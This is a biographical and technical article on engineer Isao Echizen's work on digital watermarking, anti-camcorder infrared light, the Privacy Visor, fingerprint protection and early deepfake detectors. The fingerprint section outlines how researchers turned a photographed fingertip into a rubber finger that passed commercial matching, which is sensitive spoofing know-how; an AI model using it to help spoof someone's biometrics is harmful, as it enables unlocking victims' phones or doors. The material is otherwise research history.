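# Isao Echizen: a career from digital watermarking to deepfake detection

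## Applied physics and image watermarking at Hitachi, 1995–2007

Isao Echizen is a Japanese engineer and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo. Echizen has directed NII's Global Research Center for Synthetic Media since July 2021. Echizen spent ten years at the electronics company Hitachi hiding information in pictures and films so that their owners could trace illegal copies, and later turned to detecting faces that AI has faked. This work covers both of the main technical ways to establish where a piece of media came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.

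A digital watermark is information hidden in an image, video or sound in advance, through changes too small to notice, which software can read back. Media forensics examines a media file for signs that somebody altered or generated it, without relying on a mark placed in it beforehand. Forensics matters more now that synthetic media (images, video, sound or text that AI generates, for honest or dishonest use) are common. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media, usually a face or a voice, that passes for a real person.

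The designer of a watermark detector knows which pattern to look for, and can therefore calculate how often the detector will be wrong. But the detector is useless on unmarked files, and a forger has no reason to add a watermark. A forensic detector can examine any file, but it depends on traces left by the editing or generating software, and the next version of the software may leave different ones. At Hitachi, Echizen worked almost entirely on watermarks, and returned to them much later as a way of labelling AI content.

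Echizen studied applied physics at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, received a bachelor's degree in March 1995 and a master's in March 1997, and joined Hitachi's Systems Development Laboratory in April 1997. While still working at Hitachi, Echizen received a doctorate in engineering from the same university in March 2003. The thesis was titled "Research on digital watermarking for images", according to the National Institute of Informatics' *Introduction of researcher* (2010). By then Echizen was first author of four journal papers on watermarking. Three are about making watermarks hard to see, and one is about how reliable detection results are. Hiroshi Yoshiura, who had joined Hitachi in 1981, co-wrote all four papers, and Ryoichi Sasaki, first author of a book on cryptography and watermarks, co-wrote three.

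### What a watermark has to do

*Digital Watermarking and Its Applications* (Yoshiura, Konno and Kurosu, 1998), an article in Hitachi's technical journal, describes the group's starting point. A seller of digital art could hide the rights holder's identity in a picture to claim ownership, or the buyer's identity to find out who leaked a copy. A hidden code could also signal a recorder not to copy, and hidden check data could reveal alterations. Tsutomu Matsumoto (2003), in *Overview of Information Hiding*, used "watermarking" mainly for marks that carry the maker's details and "fingerprinting" for marks that differ by recipient, while Hitachi called both "watermarking".

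A watermark is difficult to design because its two requirements conflict. The changes to the picture should be few and small so that it keeps its commercial value, but many and strong so that the mark survives when the picture is compressed, or when a dishonest buyer rescales it, alters its brightness or cuts a piece out of it. Designs outside Hitachi faced the same trade-off, which Minoru Kuribayashi described in a 2004 Kobe University thesis, *Research on Digital Watermarking Technology and Its Applications*.

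The following example of watermarking is much simpler than anything Hitachi used. A picture has 10,000 pixels, whose brightness values have a standard deviation of 50. A secret key produces a pseudorandom pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel. The marking software adds 2 to the brightness of each +1 pixel and subtracts 2 from that of each −1 pixel. To look for the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the pixel's pattern value and averages the products. In an unmarked picture, the products roughly cancel, so the average is about 0. In a marked picture, the mark adds 2 to every product, so the average is about 2. Because brightness varies across the picture, both averages have a standard deviation of 50/√10,000 = 0.5.

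If the threshold is 1, halfway between the two averages, an unmarked picture exceeds it only when chance raises its average by at least two standard deviations. This happens about 2.3% of the time, and a marked picture falls below the threshold equally often. With 40,000 pixels, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25, so the threshold is four standard deviations from either average and both error rates fall to about 0.003%. In general, the halfway threshold is *a*√*N*/(2σ) standard deviations from either average, where *a* is the size of the change, *N* is the number of pixels and σ is the variation of the picture.

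Doubling the change from 2 to 4 reduces errors as much as quadrupling the number of pixels, but makes the mark more visible. If a thief keeps only a quarter of the 10,000-pixel picture, both error rates rise to about 16%. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. For the full picture, a threshold of 1.5 lowers false alarms to about 0.13% but raises misses to 16%. Which error is worse depends on the use. Maki Yoshida pointed out in *On Optimal Detection in Digital Watermarking* that a detector's errors may lead an investigator to blame the wrong source for a leak or overlook the right one.

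Longer messages are harder to read correctly because the bits share the pixels. If 40,000 pixels carry 64 bits, each bit has only 625 pixels. With the pattern added for a 1 and subtracted for a 0, the detector would misread about 16% of the bits.

### Keeping the mark out of sight

An engineer usually cannot choose the size of the picture, so the obvious thing to work on is *a*, or how much a pixel can change before anybody sees it. This limit varies across the picture. Grass and hair hide large changes in brightness, but a clear blue sky hides almost none. Yoshiura and colleagues therefore wanted to estimate the largest change that would stay invisible at each place in the image.

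Hitachi had developed a filter that removes noise from medical scans while leaving their appearance almost unchanged, and many hospitals and clinics were using it. The group used this filter to build a procedure that alters a picture's brightness values without altering how it looks. The difference between the result and the original set the limit on how much each place in the picture could be changed. The watermarking software skipped places where this limit was small and changed the others by the full amount. In a sample landscape, it marked about 14,000 places, many in the woods and few in the flat sea.

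Several image-processing specialists compared original images with marked copies at full size and could not tell them apart. The marks also survived JPEG compression, rescaling and cropping. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Yoshiura and colleagues did not report how many specialists took part or how often detection failed.

Echizen's first journal paper, "General Quality Maintenance Module for Motion Picture Watermarking", written with Yoshiura and three others and published in November 1999, dealt with picture quality in film. A Hitachi article by Yoshiura, Fujii and Koda (2002), *Digital Watermarking Technology for Copyright Protection of Video Content*, cited it for the rule that marks should go in cluttered parts of the image, away from flat areas and outlines. The need to avoid outlines is less obvious, because on a simple measure of local variation,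 the edge of a roof against the sky is as busy as foliage. But viewers notice at once when that edge turns ragged. Echizen's second paper, published in June 2000, presented a method based on preserving contours.

In video, viewers are less likely to notice a small disturbance in a part of the frame that is moving. Echizen, Yoshiura and colleagues (2002), in *Maintaining Image Quality in Motion Picture Watermarking Based on Motion Detection*, judged how noticeable a mark would be from the motion vector (how far and in which direction a part of the picture has shifted between frames) and the amount of change, and adjusted the strength of the mark accordingly. Their method could embed 30% more watermark than a method without motion detection at equal picture quality, and the mark survived MPEG-2 compression, the standard for DVDs and digital television, better. An English-language account by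 Echizen, Yoshiura and colleagues (2004), *Improved Video Watermarking for MPEG Encoders Using Motion Analysis*, describes embedding the mark first in the macroblocks (the small squares into which MPEG divides a frame) that contain motion.

If the 30% means a stronger change at each pixel, the 2 in the illustration becomes 2.6, and with the threshold again halfway, both error rates drop from 2.3% to about 0.5%. This is a useful but incremental gain, and it would presumably be smaller for a film of people sitting still. Comparing results with and without motion detection isolates what motion contributes, but it does not show how the method would have performed against other companies' methods.

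### Estimating detection errors

Some bits will come out wrong however well the embedding works. In the illustration, the error rate was easy to calculate because the variation of the picture and the strength of the mark were both known. It is harder to calculate for a suspicious copy found on the internet, which may have been compressed by an unknown amount. Echizen, Yoshiura and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Bit-error-rate in Digital Watermarking Using Inferential Statistics*, proposed estimating the error rate from the copy itself.

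Their method applies to watermarks that, like the one in the illustration, turn each hidden bit into a statistic of the image. It assumes that these statistics follow normal distributions, or bell curves, and infers the curves from the values that the detector has just read. It fits them with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating which value belongs to which curve and refitting the curves until neither changes much. The fitted curves give the share of values that should fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A user can then act on a reliable reading and treat a doubtful one with caution, which matters when the hidden bits identify a suspect or control a machine.

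The group tested the method on real images, straight after embedding and after JPEG compression of various strengths. The measured rate of wrong bits was between 0.4 and 2.2 times the estimate. They concluded that the method is dependable if its estimate is multiplied by a safety factor of 2.2. That factor is only the worst case seen in these tests, and heavier or different processing could require a larger one. A distortion that pulls the statistics away from a bell curve would invalidate the estimate.

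Echizen and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously proposed a way to estimate this probability. The claim is somewhat too broad, because Ogawa, Nakamura and colleagues had already published a quantitative evaluation of their own video watermark's reliability in *Digital Watermarking Technique for Motion Pictures Based on Quantization* in January 2000. They too remarked that the subject had received little discussion. Estimating the probability from the detected values themselves may have been new in 2001.

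Hitachi later made a much bolder claim about reliability. According to Yoshiura and colleagues, error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that software can repair misread ones, mathematically guaranteed an error probability of 10⁻¹¹. No practicable experiment could confirm that figure, because only one error would be expected in a hundred billion trials. The figure can be no more accurate than the statistical model behind it, and the 2001 tests found that model's estimates off by a factor of about two at error rates large enough to measure.

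Error correction nevertheless brought the group its best-known academic prize, the Information Processing Society of Japan's paper award, in May 2005. The winning article, published in 2004, was on adapting error-correcting codes to watermark detection. The National Institute of Informatics' *Research Achievements (before 2008)* lists its authors, in order, as Yasuhiro Fujii (a different Fujii from the co-author of the 2002 overview), Echizen, Yamada, Tezuka and Yoshiura.

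### Products, patents and awards

Hitachi had customers for still-image watermarks by 1998. Together with the printing company Toppan, it used them in Image Mall Japan, a business that sold pictures of artworks and historic buildings. Samples carried a visible mark that only a special viewer for members could remove, and purchased pictures contained an invisible mark identifying the rights holder and buyer. The group had also devised a scheme to provide evidence that would hold up in a dispute, embedding digital signatures instead of plain identity numbers, which are easy to forge. Satellite photographs were another application.

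For video, Hitachi made a software converter that hid 64 bits in a film while compressing it to MPEG-4, the format for streaming and mobile phones. It worked even on very small pictures at 48 kilobits per second. The detector needed at least one second of video, or 30 frames. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a single tiny frame has too few pixels to carry 64 bits reliably. Averaging over frames helps, but less than adding the same number of unrelated pixels would, because neighbouring frames look similar.

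Live television required more speed, so Hitachi engineers built a circuit board with three of the company's media processors that could mark standard-definition video as it arrived. A high-definition version, which was to divide each frame among seven such boards, was still in development in 2002. Echizen co-authored a paper on the real-time device in 2004, then worked with Takaaki Yamada and others on software that did the same job on an ordinary PC. They had it running by 2005.

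The patents show how seriously Hitachi took watermarking. NII's 2010 CV lists Echizen as an inventor on 19 US patents, several with counterparts abroad. One patent family, *Control Method and Apparatus for Embedding Information in Data* (1999), covers a method for embedding copyright and copy-control information in still images and video, and is registered in ten jurisdictions, including Canada and Vietnam. Copy control was then an industry-wide concern, and Echizen sat on the data-hiding subgroup of the industry's Copy Protection Technical Working Group. Hitachi gave Echizen its President's award for technology in December 2000, and the laboratory awarded Echizen its own prizes in 2004 and 2006.

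Matsumoto complained in 2003 that many watermarking methods were in commercial use without adequate public evaluation, because their makers feared that anyone who learned the method could defeat it. Defenders replied that even a fallible watermark deters copying, because the copier cannot be sure of escaping detection. Hitachi's group published a good deal, but the tests it reported concerned ordinary processing such as compression, rotation and cropping. A determined attacker who has studied the method can do more damage, and the tests did not show how well Hitachi's watermarks would withstand one. Echizen addressed security against attackers in 2008, in a paper with Kaneko and Yoshiura that assessed watermarks by the security models of cryptography.

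By the end of the Hitachi years, Echizen was also using watermarks to check whether someone had altered a video, a purpose closer to the later work on fakes. A paper on this with Yamada, Tezuka, Singh and Yoshiura won a best paper award at an IEEE conference on information hiding in December 2006. Four months later Echizen moved to NII and soon began working on the "analog hole", which lets anyone with a camera copy a film off the screen. A watermark can trace this kind of copying but can't prevent it.

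## Protecting films, faces and fingerprints from cameras, 2007–2016

Echizen joined NII as an associate professor in April 2007 and also took a post at the Graduate University for Advanced Studies (SOKENDAI). According to the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Isao ECHIZEN*, Echizen was a visiting professor in Germany, at Freiburg in 2010 and Halle-Wittenberg in 2011, and became a full professor at NII in 2014. Most of the work from these years deals with unwanted recording, first of films and then of people.

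### The analog hole

In an interview with the institute's magazine, Echizen explained that the term "analog hole" originally described a weakness of DVD players. Studios encrypted the film on the disc so that only an approved player could decode it, but anyone could record the decoded picture from the player's analog output. Once ordinary cameras were good enough, people could copy a film by pointing a camera at the screen instead.

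In a talk at NII's open house in June, Echizen (2009) explained why the usual protections fail. Encryption keeps out people who have not paid, but it cannot stop a paying customer from passing the film on. A faculty essay by Echizen gives the example of a legitimate viewer who films the screen with a phone and uploads the result. Metadata, such as an owner's name stored alongside the picture, is easy to delete or rewrite, and may be lost when a programme moves between television, computer and phone. A dishonest user can also remove a visible mark.

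A watermark survives filming because it is part of the picture. In the cinema system that Echizen described, the distributor hides a watermark in each copy of the film to identify the cinema that receives it. When a pirate DVD turns up, the distributor reads the watermark, tells that cinema to tighten its security and looks for a culprit among the staff. But the watermark identifies only the cinema, where hundreds of people may have been present.

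From August 2007, Japanese law banned filming in cinemas even for private use, but films still leaked. *Ponyo* appeared on a Chinese video site two weeks after its release in July 2008. The film industry estimated its losses in Japan from such filming at about 18 billion yen in 2005, when box-office takings were about 198 billion. That estimate depends on how many viewers of pirate copies the industry assumed would otherwise have bought a ticket.

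### Infrared light against camcorders

Echizen wanted to spoil the recording itself, and worked on this with Takayuki Yamada, a doctoral student at SOKENDAI, and Seiichi Gohshi, an engineer at Sharp who later moved to Kogakuin University. They planned to use light that cameras register but people cannot see. Human eyes respond to wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, while the sensors in digital cameras respond from about 200 to 1,100, according to an article in SOKENDAI Journal (2010). Ultraviolet light, at the short end, can harm health, so the group chose near-infrared light at 870 nanometres. The audience would see a normal film, but a camcorder would record bright patches over it.

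NII announced the cinema version in September 2009. The group put blinking infrared lamps behind a 100-inch cinema screen. The audience cannot see the infrared light, but a camera records it as visible light, so the flicker appears in the pirate copy. The lamps blink to exploit the Bartley effect, in which a light flickering at certain rates looks brighter than a steady one. The method needs no cooperation from camera makers, unlike the copy-control codes of the Hitachi years, which work only if the recorder is built to respond to them.

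In July 2011 the National Institute of Informatics (2011) announced a version for existing computer displays, intended to prevent leaks of personal or confidential information. Three years earlier, a published paper had included a photograph, taken by an employee of a medical institution, of a screen listing CT patients. To test the new version, the group asked five students in their twenties to grade the readability of recordings of five English documents in 12-point type, using a six-grade scale. The institute reported average grades between 5.16 and 6.00 without the infrared light and between 1.05 and 1.52 with it, where anything below 2 meant barely readable at best. The difference is large enough to be convincing even with five judges, but they judged the recordings by eye, and a thief could try to clean up the image with software first.

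A simpler way to defeat the method is to put a filter that blocks infrared light over the lens. Echizen's group acknowledged in a poster that this removes the noise, with some loss of picture quality. The group responded by trying to detect the filter. Many infrared filters reflect infrared light, which an infrared camera facing the audience can pick up. Filters that absorb infrared reflect very little, so Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen proposed stronger, narrower beams to reveal those too. Against a pirate with a filter, the method could then only detect the camera, and somebody would still have to confront the person using it. A camera with a good built-in infrared filter would also block the noise, even if its owner didn't intend it to. Neither the original method nor the version with filter detection seems to have reached the market.

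### The Privacy Visor

In December 2012 Echizen presented a device that used the same infrared light to protect a person's face. He was concerned about people who appear by chance in the background of a stranger's photograph. If the stranger posts it online, face recognition could reveal who they are, and the time and location stored with the photograph could reveal where they were. In a 2011 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers identified about a third of the participants by comparing photographs of them with pictures on Facebook.

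Face recognition software first detects that part of a picture is a face, then compares that face with known ones. In *Privacy Visor*, Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013) attacked the first step, particularly the Viola–Jones method, which was then the most common detector. This method compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles. For example, if the cheeks have an average brightness of 150, the area around the eyes 90, and the threshold is 30, the difference of 60 counts in favour of a face. The detector groups many such comparisons into stages and discards a region as soon as it fails one stage.

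The group analysed a detector that others had trained on 5,000 pictures of faces and 3,000 of other things, and added up its comparisons to find which parts of a face should be bright or dark for a match. The dark parts lay around the eyes and nose. Lamps can only brighten an area, so the group targeted these parts with eleven infrared LEDs on a pair of goggles, eight around the eyes and three around the nose. If the LEDs raise the brightness of the eye area in the example from 90 to 200, the difference becomes −50 and the comparison fails.

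Ten people wore the goggles in a room while the group photographed them from 1 to 20 metres away, from the front and at angles of 10 and 20 degrees. Without the goggles, the software detected all ten faces from the front at any distance under 16 metres. The result was much the same with the goggles on and the LEDs off. With the LEDs on, the software detected nobody at any distance or angle. Echizen (2012), in *Privacy Protection Techniques Using Differences in Human and Device Sensitivity*, reported that Google's Picasa software still recognised people in all five kinds of ordinary sunglasses tried.

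The perfect score is less impressive because the group tested the goggles on the same detector it had used to position the LEDs. The room was also dim, at 67.5 lux, and the camera used a long exposure, a tenth of a second. In daylight a camera exposes for a much shorter time and collects less of the LEDs' light. NII Today's *Get Control of Personal Data Back in Our Hands* (2014) reports that the goggles needed a battery and failed against professional cameras, which do not register infrared.

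The next version therefore used visible light and no power. It put reflective material over the parts of the face that normally appear dark to a detector, and absorbent material over those that normally appear bright. No camera filter can remove this effect without spoiling the photograph, but the effect was weaker indoors. Echizen reported in *PrivacyVisor* that, in a test with ten wearers at 1 to 22 metres, the software still detected up to 30% of them at some distances. A later prototype of the commercial model did better in more realistic conditions. Six people wore it in light ranging from dim rooms to bright daylight, and a detector from Google's Android system correctly located a face in only 5 of 324 photographs. In another 23 it reported a face in the wrong position. This is better evidence than the first test because it used a different detector and varied light, though the distances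 were only 2 to 4.8 metres and Echizen gave no detection rate for the same people without the visor.

Echizen developed the visor with firms in Sabae, a city known for making spectacle frames. One of them, the mould maker Maezawa Kanagata, spent about four years on joint research with NII and designed its own smaller version, according to a Japanese government profile of the firm. The model NII demonstrated in 2015 had a white patterned plastic sheet that reflected overhead light towards the camera and cut the light reaching the wearer's eyes by about half, according to CIO's *How Japan's Privacy Visor fools face-recognition cameras*. A crowdfunding campaign reached its target of 2 million yen in about two weeks, which would have paid for at most 100 pairs at the early price of about 20,000 yen.

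The visor went on sale through the trading company Nissey, at a planned price of 30,000 yen. The Japan Times (2016) described Nissey's titanium-framed model that May, and a model with mirrored lenses followed in October. Shin'ichi Satoh, a face recognition specialist at NII, told Communications of the ACM that some celebrities might buy it, but he doubted that many others would. He thought criminals were unlikely to bother with it because they have more thorough ways of hiding their faces. Echizen accepted that airports and banks might have to ban it.

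Software was a bigger problem for the visor than cameras were. The artist Adam Harvey, who had earlier designed face paint to confuse detectors, told The Washington Times (2015) that the LEDs appeared to exploit a vulnerability, and software makers can usually fix a vulnerability once they know of it. The Viola–Jones method has since been largely replaced by neural networks, which can learn from huge numbers of photographs, including ones of badly lit and partly covered faces. The published tests give little reason to expect the visor to work against neural networks. Even in 2016, a searcher could skip the detection step by marking the face in the photograph by hand. Recognition was also improving. Echizen's leaflet on the visor cited a trial in which the Russian service FindFace identified 70 of 100 people from photographs.

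### Fingerprints in photographs

In January 2017 Echizen warned in the Japanese press that people who make a peace sign in photographs may be exposing their fingerprints. Media around the world covered the warning. Tech Wire Asia's *Japan* (2017) reported that Echizen and Tateo Ogane, an engineer at NII, demonstrated the risk for news cameras by extracting Echizen's fingerprints from a photograph taken at 3 metres with a digital SLR and a 135 mm lens.

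In *BiometricJammer* (2018), Echizen and Ogane describe how they made a rubber finger from a picture of a fingertip. They scaled the picture to the resolution of a fingerprint sensor, about 500 pixels per inch. They then turned each pixel black or white by comparing it with the average of a surrounding square 11 pixels wide, close to the spacing of the ridges. This brings out the ridges and suppresses uneven lighting. They printed the result on a transparent sheet and used a stamp-making machine to produce the rubber finger.

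Commercial matching software scored each copy for similarity to the real finger. The software's threshold is −12 log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is the accepted chance of wrongly accepting a stranger, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 requires a score of 48. All the rubber fingers in the test scored above 48. In a separate test with photographs of four people's right thumbs, the software matched all four thumbs when they were photographed from up to 2 metres away, and some from 3 metres.

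The National Institute of Informatics (2017) called this the first extraction of a usable fingerprint from 3 metres. A German hacker had already obtained a politician's fingerprint from photographs in 2014, and had also shown that a fake finger made from a photograph could unlock a phone.

A rough calculation suggests that, among the holiday pictures people post, a selfie is a more plausible source of fingerprints than a snapshot taken across a room. At 3 metres, a 135 mm lens forms an image about 1/21 of life size. Fingerprint ridges are about 0.5 mm apart, so their images are about 0.024 mm apart on the sensor, or five pixels if each pixel is 0.005 mm wide. At the same distance, a typical phone of 2017, with a 4 mm lens and pixels of 0.0012 mm, would have put the ridges about half a pixel apart, which is too close to separate. The phone would have had to be within about 80 cm to get two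 pixels per ridge, the theoretical minimum.

Echizen and Ogane wrote that most photographs are unsuitable for copying fingerprints because the camera focuses elsewhere or the hand moves. In a television interview reported by ID Tech Wire, Echizen said that the technique also needs strong lighting. A thief with a good copy would still need the victim's phone or access to a door that the fingerprint unlocks. The warning was justified for someone targeted by a photographer with good equipment, but the emphasis on the peace sign exaggerated the risk to everybody else. Better cameras increase that risk. With pixels of the same size, a phone lens with four times the focal length can capture the same detail from four times as far away.

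The proposed protection, BiometricJammer, was a thin transparent fingertip coating with a white pattern. In a photograph, the pattern creates false ridge endings and hides real ones. A contact sensor can still measure the ridges through the coating if each of its two layers is less than 0.05 mm thick. An attacker might paint over the pattern in skin colour, so Echizen and Ogane simulated this on nine dot patterns. They recommended covering at least 40% of the skin, with no more than 10 lines of dots per inch.

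Their prototype, made with acrylic paint and a nail-art template, had 13 lines per inch, slightly outside that recommendation. It still prevented every match from a photograph, with or without the skin-colour trick. On real sensors, the commercial software recognised three of the four coated thumbs in every trial, and the fourth person's failures came from placing the finger inconsistently. A free program from the US standards institute NIST never recognised one of the thumbs on one type of sensor, because the paint was too thick and the program treated the gaps as real features. The commercial program repaired those gaps. This helps the wearer at the sensor, but a thief would also want software that can make such repairs, and filling in dots with a flat colour is about the simplest repair to try.

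### From works to people

Echizen's interest in protecting people began before the visor. The project with Freiburg adapted watermarks to personal data such as health records, so that people could check whether a company shared their data only as agreed. The grants listed in the National Institute of Informatics' *ECHIZEN Isao* show a similar shift from films to people, covering the re-recording of films in 2010–2011, face detection from 2012 and fingerprints in 2016–2017, though work on the analog hole continued until 2014.

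Echizen received the Docomo Mobile Science Award in October 2014 and an award from Japan's Institute of Information Security in March 2016 for contributing to a culture of security. In 2017 Echizen was a fellow of the IEICE, the Japanese institute of electronics and communication engineers.

The visor and the fingertip coating left the work of protection to individuals, who had to wear something odd every day to prevent a harm that most of them would never notice. A film studio, by contrast, can pay for lamps behind a screen, and it loses money if it does nothing. The visor and coating also worked only at the moment of capture and could do nothing about photographs already online. In 2016 Echizen joined a project on how others might use such material and AI to make convincing copies of a person's face or voice.

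## Early deepfake detectors and the people behind them, 2016–2020

The project began in May 2016, more than a year before the first deepfakes appeared. Its leader was Noboru Babaguchi, an engineering professor at Osaka University who had studied how to protect people's privacy in images, and Echizen was co-investigator. The team coined the term "media clone" for AI-made media that closely resembles the real thing. In *Communication System for Defending against Attacks of Media Clones*, Babaguchi gave the typical example of a fraudster who imitates the voice of the victim's relative or friend.

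In the plan, Alice sends a genuine video or recording to Bob. Eve secretly collects information about Alice, uses it to forge media of her, and sends the forgery to Bob. The team wanted to make that information harder to collect, as the visor and the fingertip coating did, and to build software that would warn Bob. It also planned to make its own clones for testing. KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, records a budget of about 157 million yen up to March 2021. According to the project's 2017 report in KAKEN, the team was then disguising the silhouettes of people walking, protecting fingerprints in photographs and improving its cloned voices.

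### Yamagishi and Nguyen

Junichi Yamagishi, who joined the project as a collaborator, had spent about ten years making synthetic voices. Yamagishi did doctoral research at the Tokyo Institute of Technology from 2002 to 2006, then moved to the University of Edinburgh, automated voice cloning and cloned 1,000 people's voices. In the last years in Edinburgh, between 2011 and 2013, Yamagishi realised that attackers could use such clones, according to *Countermeasures Against the Misuse of Voice-generating AI and Voice Clones* (Yamagishi, 2025). Yamagishi then joined NII, and in 2015 released a database for testing whether software can tell synthetic speech from real speech. That year Yamagishi and Babaguchi became co-investigators on a KAKEN grant that Echizen led, *Platform for multimedia data protection and practical use based on user preferences*, which dealt with biometric spoofing.

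Echizen's publication list shows two 2016 papers on voices with Yamagishi. The March paper, with Kei Hashimoto, is about a sound that makes it harder for software to verify who is speaking. The June paper, with Shiota and others, is about checking whether a live person is talking into the microphone. The check relies on the popping noise a speaker's breath makes when it hits a microphone, since a loudspeaker playing a recording has no breath. The speaker must be close to the microphone, so the check suits a telephone login better than a video found online.

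Huy H. Nguyen did most of the later work on faces. Nguyen graduated from the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City in 2013, with a thesis on detecting computer viruses, and spent six months of 2015 as an intern in Echizen's laboratory. The internship led to a paper on telling computer-generated faces from photographs. According to Nguyen's CV (2025), Nguyen then studied for a doctorate at SOKENDAI from 2016 to 2022, advised by Yamagishi and Echizen. Nguyen stayed at NII as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a project assistant professor. In April 2025 Nguyen moved to SB Intuitions, an AI company in the SoftBank group, but remains a visiting associate professor at NII.

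### MesoNet

"Deepfake" was originally the name of a face-swapping tool that appeared in autumn 2017 and that people used mainly to make pornography. The tool uses autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from them. The user trains one autoencoder on pictures of person A and another on pictures of person B, but the two share an encoder. The encoder learns what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as lighting and expression, while each decoder learns one person's features. To put B's face on A, the user encodes a frame of A and decodes it with B's decoder.

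The original tool worked on faces only 64 pixels wide, and its encoder reduced the 12,288 values in each picture to 1,024. This lost fine detail, so the new face often looked slightly blurred next to the untouched background.

In *MesoNet* (2018), Darius Afchar, Vincent Nozick, Yamagishi and Echizen built a detector that can pick up this blur. Afchar was at the École des Ponts ParisTech near Paris, and Nozick worked at a French-Japanese laboratory. Compression destroys the fine noise that many forensic methods rely on, and people looking at a whole face struggle to spot a good forgery, so the group looked for signs at an intermediate, or mesoscopic, scale, which gave the detector its name.

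The detector takes a face from a single frame, at 256 by 256 pixels, and passes it through four layers, each of which applies small filters and shrinks the image. Two more layers turn the result into a score for real or fake. For a video, the software averages the scores of its frames. The simpler version, Meso-4, has 27,977 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The other, MesoInception-4, has 28,615 and applies filters of several sizes at once in its first two layers. Both are tiny for neural networks, and an ordinary computer could train them in a few hours.

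No collection of deepfakes existed, so the group downloaded 175 forged videos from the internet and extracted the faces with the Viola–Jones detector, which the Privacy Visor had been built to defeat. It added real faces from other online videos. MesoInception-4 was 91.7% accurate on a test set of 2,889 forged and 4,259 real faces. Averaging its predictions over each video raised the accuracy to 98.4%.

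The group also trained the networks separately on Face2Face, a 2016 method that transfers one person's expressions to another's face without deep learning. Both networks classified 95.3% of lightly compressed Face2Face videos correctly. Under strong compression, they classified only 81% to 83% of single frames correctly.

To see what the networks had learned, the group looked at which parts of a picture activated the networks' filters. Real faces produced strong activity around the eyes, and forged ones in the background, which fits the explanation about blur. The 98.4% is a good result for the fakes of 2018, but it depends partly on a flaw that a better generator could remove. The group tried to match the resolutions of the real and forged faces, but the faces came from different videos, so the network may also have learned other differences between the two sets.

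### Capsule-Forensics

A month after the MesoNet preprint, Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen described a larger detector in *Capsule-Forensics* (2018) and presented it at a conference in 2019. They wanted one design to detect several kinds of forgery, including a photograph or video held up to a camera to fool a face login.

The software crops the face and scales it to 128 by 128 pixels. It then passes the face through the early layers of VGG-19, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. These layers already respond to edges and textures, so the detector doesn't have to learn to detect them from a small set of fakes. Their output goes to three "capsules", small networks that start from different random settings and so learn to detect somewhat different features. Each capsule computes the mean and variance of each filter's output and produces a vector, or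 list of numbers.

A procedure called dynamic routing combines the vectors. Each capsule contributes one vector for "real" and one for "fake". The procedure adds up the vectors for each answer with equal weights and shortens the total to a length below 1. It then increases the weight of vectors that point the same way as the total, reduces that of vectors that point the opposite way, and adds them up again.

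Suppose two capsules vote (1, 0) for "fake", the third votes (−1, 0), and all votes for "real" are zero. With weights of 0.5, the total for "fake" is (0.5, 0). The shortening formula turns a length *s* into *s*²/(1 + *s*²), so 0.5 becomes 0.2. The weight of the two agreeing capsules then rises to about 0.55, and the third's falls to about 0.45. The new total is 0.65, which shortens to about 0.3.

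Capsule-Forensics has about 2.8 million parameters, a hundred times as many as MesoNet. On the MesoNet group's collection of deepfakes, its best version correctly classified 95.9% of frames and 99.2% of videos, compared with 91.7% and 98.4% for MesoInception-4. It also made no errors on a standard set of attacks on face logins.

In slides for a government panel in November 2023, Echizen reported equal error rates for detecting Face2Face forgeries of 0.67% without compression, 2.67% with light compression and 17.0% with strong compression. A detector gives each frame a score, and frames above a chosen threshold count as fake. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags real frames as often as it misses fakes. On the 1,500 real and 1,500 forged test frames, the reported rates correspond to about 10, 40 and 255 errors of each kind.

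The 2018 paper reports accuracy instead of EER. At the equal-error threshold, accuracy is 100% minus the EER, so the EERs in the slides correspond to accuracies of 99.3%, 97.3% and 83.0%. The paper gives 99.4%, 96.5% and 81.0% for the version trained with added random noise, and 99.1%, 97.1% and 81.2% for the version without it. The figures agree well, and a different threshold could account for the gap under strong compression. However, the test frames come from only 150 real and 150 forged videos, so ten wrong frames could all belong to one video.

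A detector with a low equal error rate (EER) can still raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 videos are fake, a detector that is wrong 2.67% of the time catches nearly all ten but also flags about 26 real ones. With an error rate of 17%, it catches about eight and flags about 168 real ones. Capsule-Forensics also lost its lead over the much smaller Meso-4 on strongly compressed frames, 83.2% of which Meso-4 classified correctly.

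In *Use of a Capsule Network to Detect Fake Images and Videos* (2019), Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen described a later version that used larger pictures and ten capsules. They gave it a harder test on *FaceForensics++* (2019), a dataset built from 1,000 real videos, with three forgery methods and all three compression levels mixed together. Its equal error rate (EER) was 10.3%, compared with 15.7% for the old version. Xception, a standard network with five times as many parameters, needed more computing power but was about as accurate, with an EER of 10.0%.

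### Marking the altered region

A verdict of "fake" alone gives a journalist or investigator little to check, so Nguyen, Fang and colleagues built a network that also marks the altered part of the face (*Multi-task Learning For Detecting and Segmenting Manipulated Facial Images and Videos*, 2019). The shape of that area can suggest which method the forger used. Deepfakes left a rectangle, FaceSwap (a method based on computer graphics) a polygon, and Face2Face a smooth mask over most of the skin.

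An encoder reduces the face to 128 features, split into two halves. Training makes one half active for real faces and the other for fakes, so the detector classifies a face by comparing their activity. The features also go to a decoder with two branches. One produces a mask of the altered area, and the other rebuilds the original picture, which makes the encoder keep useful detail. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of the errors in all three tasks.

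The group trained the network on 704 real videos and 704 Face2Face forgeries. On new videos forged with the same method, it classified 92.8% of frames correctly, with an equal error rate of 8.2%. Its masks labeled 90.3% of pixels correctly. But a similar network that didn't draw masks classified 93.6% of frames correctly, so drawing masks did not improve classification in this test.

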